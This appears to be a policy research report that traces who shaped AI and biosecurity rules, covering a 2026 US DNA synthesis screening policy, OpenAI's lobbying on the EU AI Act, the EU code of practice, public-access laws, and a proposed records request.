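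Officials had reasons of their own to act that autumn. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, warned on 2 October that a stricter phase of the 2024 framework would begin on the 13th and that the government had not published the guidance it had promised. NSTM-6 replaced the framework 23 days after the stricter phase was due to begin. In July the White House had also released a policy on high-risk biological research that the same executive order had called for. The release of both documents within four months suggests that officials were working through overdue tasks. A draft of NSTM-6 from before June would rule out the letter as the reason they started writing, though the letter might still have made them finish.

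### Verdicts

The verdicts below concern the text of NSTM-6. "Unassigned" means that the evidence does not favour any one source enough to name it.

| Provision | Most likely source | Confidence | Outside influence the evidence allows | Evidence that could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified suppliers: funding condition | Executive Order 14110, renewed by Executive Order 14292 | High | None from the 2025 and 2026 requests | Records of who proposed the condition in 2023 |
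| Certified suppliers: testing by NIST | Unassigned | Low | ARI plausibly contributed, along with supporters of the Senate bill | A draft from before 9 July 2025 that already included testing |
| 50-nucleotide threshold | HHS guidance of 2023 and the 2024 framework | High | None on the number from ARI, which also failed to get an earlier date | Advice to HHS during the drafting of the 2023 guidance |
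| Benchtop machines: customer checks | HHS guidance of 2023 and the 2024 framework | High | None from the 2025 and 2026 requests | Advice to HHS or OSTP before April 2024 |
| Benchtop machines: authorisation of each job | Unassigned | Low | ARI or a manufacturer may have supplied the idea | Dated messages between OSTP and either of them |
| Record keeping | HHS guidance, with the source of the eight-year figure still to confirm | Moderate | The June letter may have helped make it binding or widen it | A draft from before June 2026 without the requirement |
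| Penalties | Executive Order 14292 | High | ARI may have helped keep them | Drafts of the order, or requests sent before May 2025 |

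## OpenAI and the EU AI Act: what freedom-of-information records show

Most of the evidence that could change the verdicts on the US screening policy is in unpublished drafts and messages between officials and outside groups. Researchers usually have to request such records under freedom-of-information laws. The best-known release in AI policy concerns OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The records deal with the risk class of general-purpose models and have almost nothing to do with biosecurity, but they are useful because they contain OpenAI's proposed wording, which researchers can compare with later changes to the Act's text.

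The Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems and identifies most of them through a list of uses, such as choosing whom to hire. A model that can write job adverts, poems or exam questions doesn't fit such a list easily. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament each drafted changes, then negotiated a common text.

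### What OpenAI asked for

In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) reported for TIME on documents the Commission had released. They include official records of meetings with OpenAI in June 2022 and March 2023, and a seven-page paper the company sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022.

In the paper, OpenAI argued that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system "by itself", though customers could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI also suggested changes to particular clauses. The table compares its main requests with the Act the EU adopted in 2024.

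| OpenAI's request, September 2022 | Act as adopted in 2024 | Earlier or rival source |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose systems if the provider rules out high-risk uses, checks for misuse and reduces the risk | A separate chapter of duties for general-purpose models | The Council's French presidency had drafted an exemption by June 2022 |
| Drop an entry making systems high-risk if readers could mistake their text for a person's | No such entry, but transparency rules for AI-generated content | Parliament's negotiators deleted the entry |
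| Allow safety updates without a new assessment | No general exemption for safety updates | – |
| Limit the education and employment entries to uses with a material impact on people's opportunities | Entries still broad, but an exemption for systems that don't materially influence decisions | The Council's December 2022 position exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision |
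| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | Allowed, on conditions | The Council's Czech presidency had proposed this in July 2022 |

OpenAI got the entry on generated text removed and got something close to what it wanted on education and employment. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, read the paper for TIME and said of the deleted entry, "They got what they asked for", which is a statement about preference attainment. TIME described the June 2023 text as final, but it was Parliament's negotiating position, and the EU adopted the law a year later.

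OpenAI cannot have been the source of the power to remove uses from the list, because the Czech proposal for that power came before OpenAI's paper, which welcomes it. The dates also weaken the case that OpenAI was the source of the general-purpose exemption. The Council's draft already contained one, and OpenAI objected mainly to a sentence that cancelled it when a provider had reason to expect misuse.

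### What the records leave open

The deleted entry on generated text came from a Parliament report of April 2022. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023), citing people close to the talks, reports that Parliament's negotiators removed it about a year later. But OpenAI sent its paper to the Commission and the Council, so the released records don't show that it reached the people who made the change. OpenAI may also have written to members of Parliament, but the Commission's files would not normally contain those letters.

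Other companies and trade groups had similar aims. Perrigo reports that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses rather than on those that build general models. *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act*, from the software trade group BSA and other associations, responded to the French presidency's first proposal, of May 2022. One signatory was the industry confederation of the Czech Republic, which took over the Council presidency that July.

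The US government also objected. Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (October 2022) made public a document in which US officials warned that imposing the Act's risk-management duties on every provider of general-purpose AI would be "very burdensome, technically difficult and in some cases impossible".

The Commission's original approach also made this result more likely. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) quotes a Commission policy paper of February 2020 that judged risk by an application's sector and intended use. A model with no single intended use didn't fit this approach, so officials who kept to it would not have called GPT-3 high-risk.

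The exemption for systems that only assist a decision is a more plausible case of OpenAI's influence. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told TIME that it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The company had given specific examples, such as drafting job descriptions for a person to edit. But the Council settled on its own version within three months of receiving the paper, and many employers and software firms had the same interest. Both the request and the final clause use the idea of a "material" effect, which is too common in legal drafting to identify a source.

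OpenAI told TIME that it had commented "at the request of policymakers" and that the Act had "evolved substantially" since then. Its spokesperson said the company supported Parliament's separate category for "foundation models", large models trained on a great deal of data. The spokesperson neither claimed nor denied that the paper had changed the text. If officials asked for the paper, OpenAI may have supplied an argument they were already looking for.

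The Commission's note of the March 2023 meeting is the closest the records come to biosecurity. According to the note, OpenAI told officials that it could adjust its models' instructions so that they refused to explain how to create dangerous substances. OpenAI proposed no provision on the subject at the meeting or in the 2022 paper.

### Biological risk in the Act and the code of practice

The Act mentions biological weapons mainly in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain a law's purpose. The recital lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, developers of those models should assess these risks.

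The four-part list is standard in security policy, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used it about six weeks before EU negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Finding it in a lobbying letter would therefore be weak evidence of influence. The recital came before the code, so comments on the code could not have introduced the topic of biological risk. At most they could have influenced how the code defines the risk or how developers must test for it.

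Researchers can date changes in those details because the Commission published successive drafts. The first came out on 14 November 2024 and the final version on 10 July 2025, according to AGORA's entry for the transparency chapter. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had two commitments for every provider of general-purpose models and 16 more for the most advanced ones. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) counts 40 measures in the fourth and final version.

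The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting. According to the Commission, participants could comment during meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts, which the Commission held under the Chatham House rule. This rule lets people repeat what they heard but not say who said it. The Commission gave other participants only high-level minutes of these workshops. Even if it released all the minutes, they might not show which company asked for a change.

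Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, investigated the drafting of the code through interviews and lobby papers. They concluded that technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI, Euronews (2025) reported. The US mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June, Corporate Europe Observatory was preparing a complaint alleging that consultancies hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. These findings are good evidence of unequal access, but linking that access to the biological provisions would require submissions about those provisions.

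The Commission holds hundreds of written submissions from a consultation that closed on 18 September 2024, before the drafting began. It had warned respondents that it might publish their answers. Two academics requested the submissions in January 2025. In *All responses to the consultation on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI*, Veale first had to supply a postal address. Because the address was in London, the Commission then told him that it no longer accepted requests from non-EU citizens. It later processed his request after he cut it to 15 documents, but left out files that respondents had attached. Veale pointed out that in many cases the attachment was the whole response. In November 2025 he was still waiting for an overdue review.

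In *Consultation on 'Trustworthy General-Purpose AI'*, Gorwa narrowed his request to the 22 submissions from model providers, which the Commission had already identified. The Commission missed its deadlines, then sent him two batches totalling 19 files, some of which may be covering letters. The submissions are a good place to look for companies' early views on biological risk. The Commission also holds about 100 feedback forms on the third draft from the working group on risk assessment, which could show who wanted the biological wording changed before the final version.

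In another case, about the Act itself, the Commission refused some documents outright. *The European Commission's refusal to give public access to documents* (2024), from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, concerns a complaint by a non-governmental organisation. What appears to be the same complaint began with an April 2023 request for the trade department's documents on the Act. The Ombudsman found that the Commission identified 14 documents four months later. The Commission released three in full and seven with personal data removed, withheld parts of two, and refused the other two entirely. It settled the matter in November 2024, after the Act had become law.

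### What access laws let officials withhold

Three laws decide most of what a researcher can get on AI and biosecurity. The table gives their main exemptions.

| Material | US Freedom of Information Act | EU Regulation 1049/2001 | UK Freedom of Information Act 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' internal deliberations | Exemption 5 | Article 4(3), decision-making | Section 35, policy formulation; section 36, conduct of public affairs |
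| Security | Exemption 1, classified material | Article 4(1)(a), including defence and international relations | Sections 23 and 24, security bodies and national security |
| Companies' confidential information | Exemption 4 | Article 4(2), commercial interests | Section 43, commercial interests |
| Personal data | Exemption 6 | Article 4(1)(b) | Section 40 |
| Normal time limit | 20 working days | 15 working days | 20 working days |

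UK and EU officials must weigh the public interest in releasing some of this material, including commercial information and policy discussions. US law has no general public-interest test, although agencies must expect some harm from disclosure before withholding internal deliberations.

EU officials can sometimes refuse whole categories of documents, such as those in ongoing antitrust investigations, without explaining each refusal. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that applicants then have to argue for the release of documents they haven't seen. Documents about legislation should be easier to get. The European Ombudsman's decision on how the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union and the Commission handle requests for them cites the EU's top court, which wants exceptions to access interpreted "all the more strictly"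 for such documents. The code of practice is not legislation, so that rule may protect requests about the Act better than requests about the code.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act covers the White House science office, OSTP, but not the National Security Council or the president's closest advisers. This limits what anyone can learn about the council's part in the AI Action Plan. Researchers studying Executive Order 14110 can start requesting President Biden's White House records in January 2030, five years after he left office, though he can restrict some for longer.

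The exemptions affect some kinds of evidence more than others. The US Supreme Court decided in 2001 that letters from outsiders pursuing their own interests don't count as internal deliberations, so a researcher can often get the letter an institute sent to an agency, apart from any confidential business details. But the institute may already have published it. An email in which an official tells a colleague to copy a paragraph from the letter would be direct evidence of influence, but agencies can usually withhold it under Exemption 5. A release that contains only incoming letters is therefore weak evidence that officials ignored them.

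Security exemptions matter more for biosecurity than for most other policy. Officials have good reason to withhold an assessment of what a model can do with a pathogen. But that assessment may explain why a policy set a particular threshold, and a researcher who can't see it may give too much credit to a think tank whose public report recommended a similar number.

Records can arrive too late to be useful in a live debate. According to Mondaq, the legal advocacy group Democracy Forward sued on 1 October 2025 over records requests it had filed in June and July about the use of AI in federal rulemaking. The European Commission (2025) reports receiving 6,938 requests in 2024 and 641 requests to review its replies. Researchers who can't wait or sue will tend to study texts whose records were easy to get.

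### Contacts before a draft exists

An agency's files can sometimes reveal lobbying before the first draft. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters studied 90 rules on toxic air pollution that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued between 1994 and 2009. The agency's logs showed an average of 178 letters, calls and meetings per rule before it published a proposal.

| Average per rule | Industry | Public interest groups |
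|---|---|---|
| Informal contacts before the proposal | 84 | 0.7 |
| Written exchanges before the proposal that followed EPA information requests | 86 | – |
| Public comments on the proposal | 35 | 2.4 |

By these averages, industry had 120 informal contacts for every one from a public interest group, though the paper's text gives a ratio of 170 or more. State regulators had about nine contacts per rule. The gap was smaller in the public comments, but industry still sent 81% of them.

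Wagner and colleagues also coded how the EPA changed its proposals after the comments. On average, the agency made changes on 13 of 22 significant issues, and 83% of the changes weakened the rule. The EPA seldom named the commenter behind a change, so the researchers assumed that industry wanted weaker text and public interest groups wanted stronger text. Their coders often disagreed on some measures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

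Industry may have had influence beyond those changes, since the proposal itself followed months or years of contact. Wagner and colleagues quote a company official who spent about nine months preparing 300 pages of regulation and supporting material, then gave them to the agency before it had properly started its own work. The official claimed "a tremendous impact".

Counting contacts can also miss influence. Courts set deadlines for 66 of the 90 rules, and Wagner and colleagues think environmental groups brought most or all of the lawsuits that led to those deadlines. These groups probably influenced when the rules appeared far more than their few meetings suggest.

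Governments need AI companies to let them test models, much as the EPA needed industry's data about its factories. But governments also need the few specialists who understand both AI and pathogens, some of whom work at universities and nonprofits. The imbalance in contacts may therefore be smaller in AI biosecurity than in the EPA case, although there are no comparable counts.

The EPA did not have to log contacts before a proposal. Former employees suggested that staff who did keep a log didn't favour one side, but another agency might record almost nothing. Written contacts are also overrepresented in records. A company that sends a seven-page paper leaves more evidence than a scientist who explains the same point by telephone, even if the call changed the text. In meeting notes, officials write down what they think is worth recording, which is often the visitor's position and seldom their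 own reaction.

The published copy of OpenAI's paper has a Commission registration stamp of 11 May 2023, eight months after the company sent it. Officials may have registered it only when someone asked for it. If so, a researcher who searched the Commission's register in the winter of 2022–23 would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI had sent nothing.

### A request that could test one clause

No publicly released records from the US, the UK or the EU seem to show how officials drafted a biosecurity clause in an AI policy. The closest are the hiring records behind the Washington Examiner's article on Executive Order 14110 and the 146 comments on AI dockets that University of Washington researchers obtained on request, though those comments may not concern biology.

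A good clause to test is the 2026 US screening policy's rule on authorising each job on a benchtop DNA synthesiser, because the public evidence leaves its source open. A researcher could send the same request to OSTP and to NIST, the standards agency, for:

- messages and attachments about authorising individual jobs on benchtop machines, sent by ARI, the manufacturers, the Institute for Progress or Sentinel Bio between 29 April 2024, when the government published its earlier framework, and 5 November 2026;
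- the first draft of the policy that contains the rule, or, if the agency withholds the draft, its date and the names of the offices that received it;
- calendar entries for meetings with those organisations during the same period.

The request should leave out technical details of how the control works, because they could help someone defeat it and would invite a security refusal. Requesting the draft separately may also keep an argument about Exemption 5 from delaying the letters. If an agency withholds the draft and the researcher sues, courts commonly require it to list the withheld documents with their dates, authors and recipients. That list could show when the rule first appeared, even if the agency never releases the draft.

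If a manufacturer proposed job-by-job authorisation before ARI sent its recommendations on 9 July 2025, and the rule entered the draft soon afterwards, the manufacturer would become the leading candidate. If the rule was in a draft before any of these groups wrote, their letters can't have introduced it, and the researcher would have to question officials or look for older advice. If the agencies found no relevant letters, the case for outside influence would weaken only a little, because the idea could have reached the drafters in a conversation or through the National Security Council.
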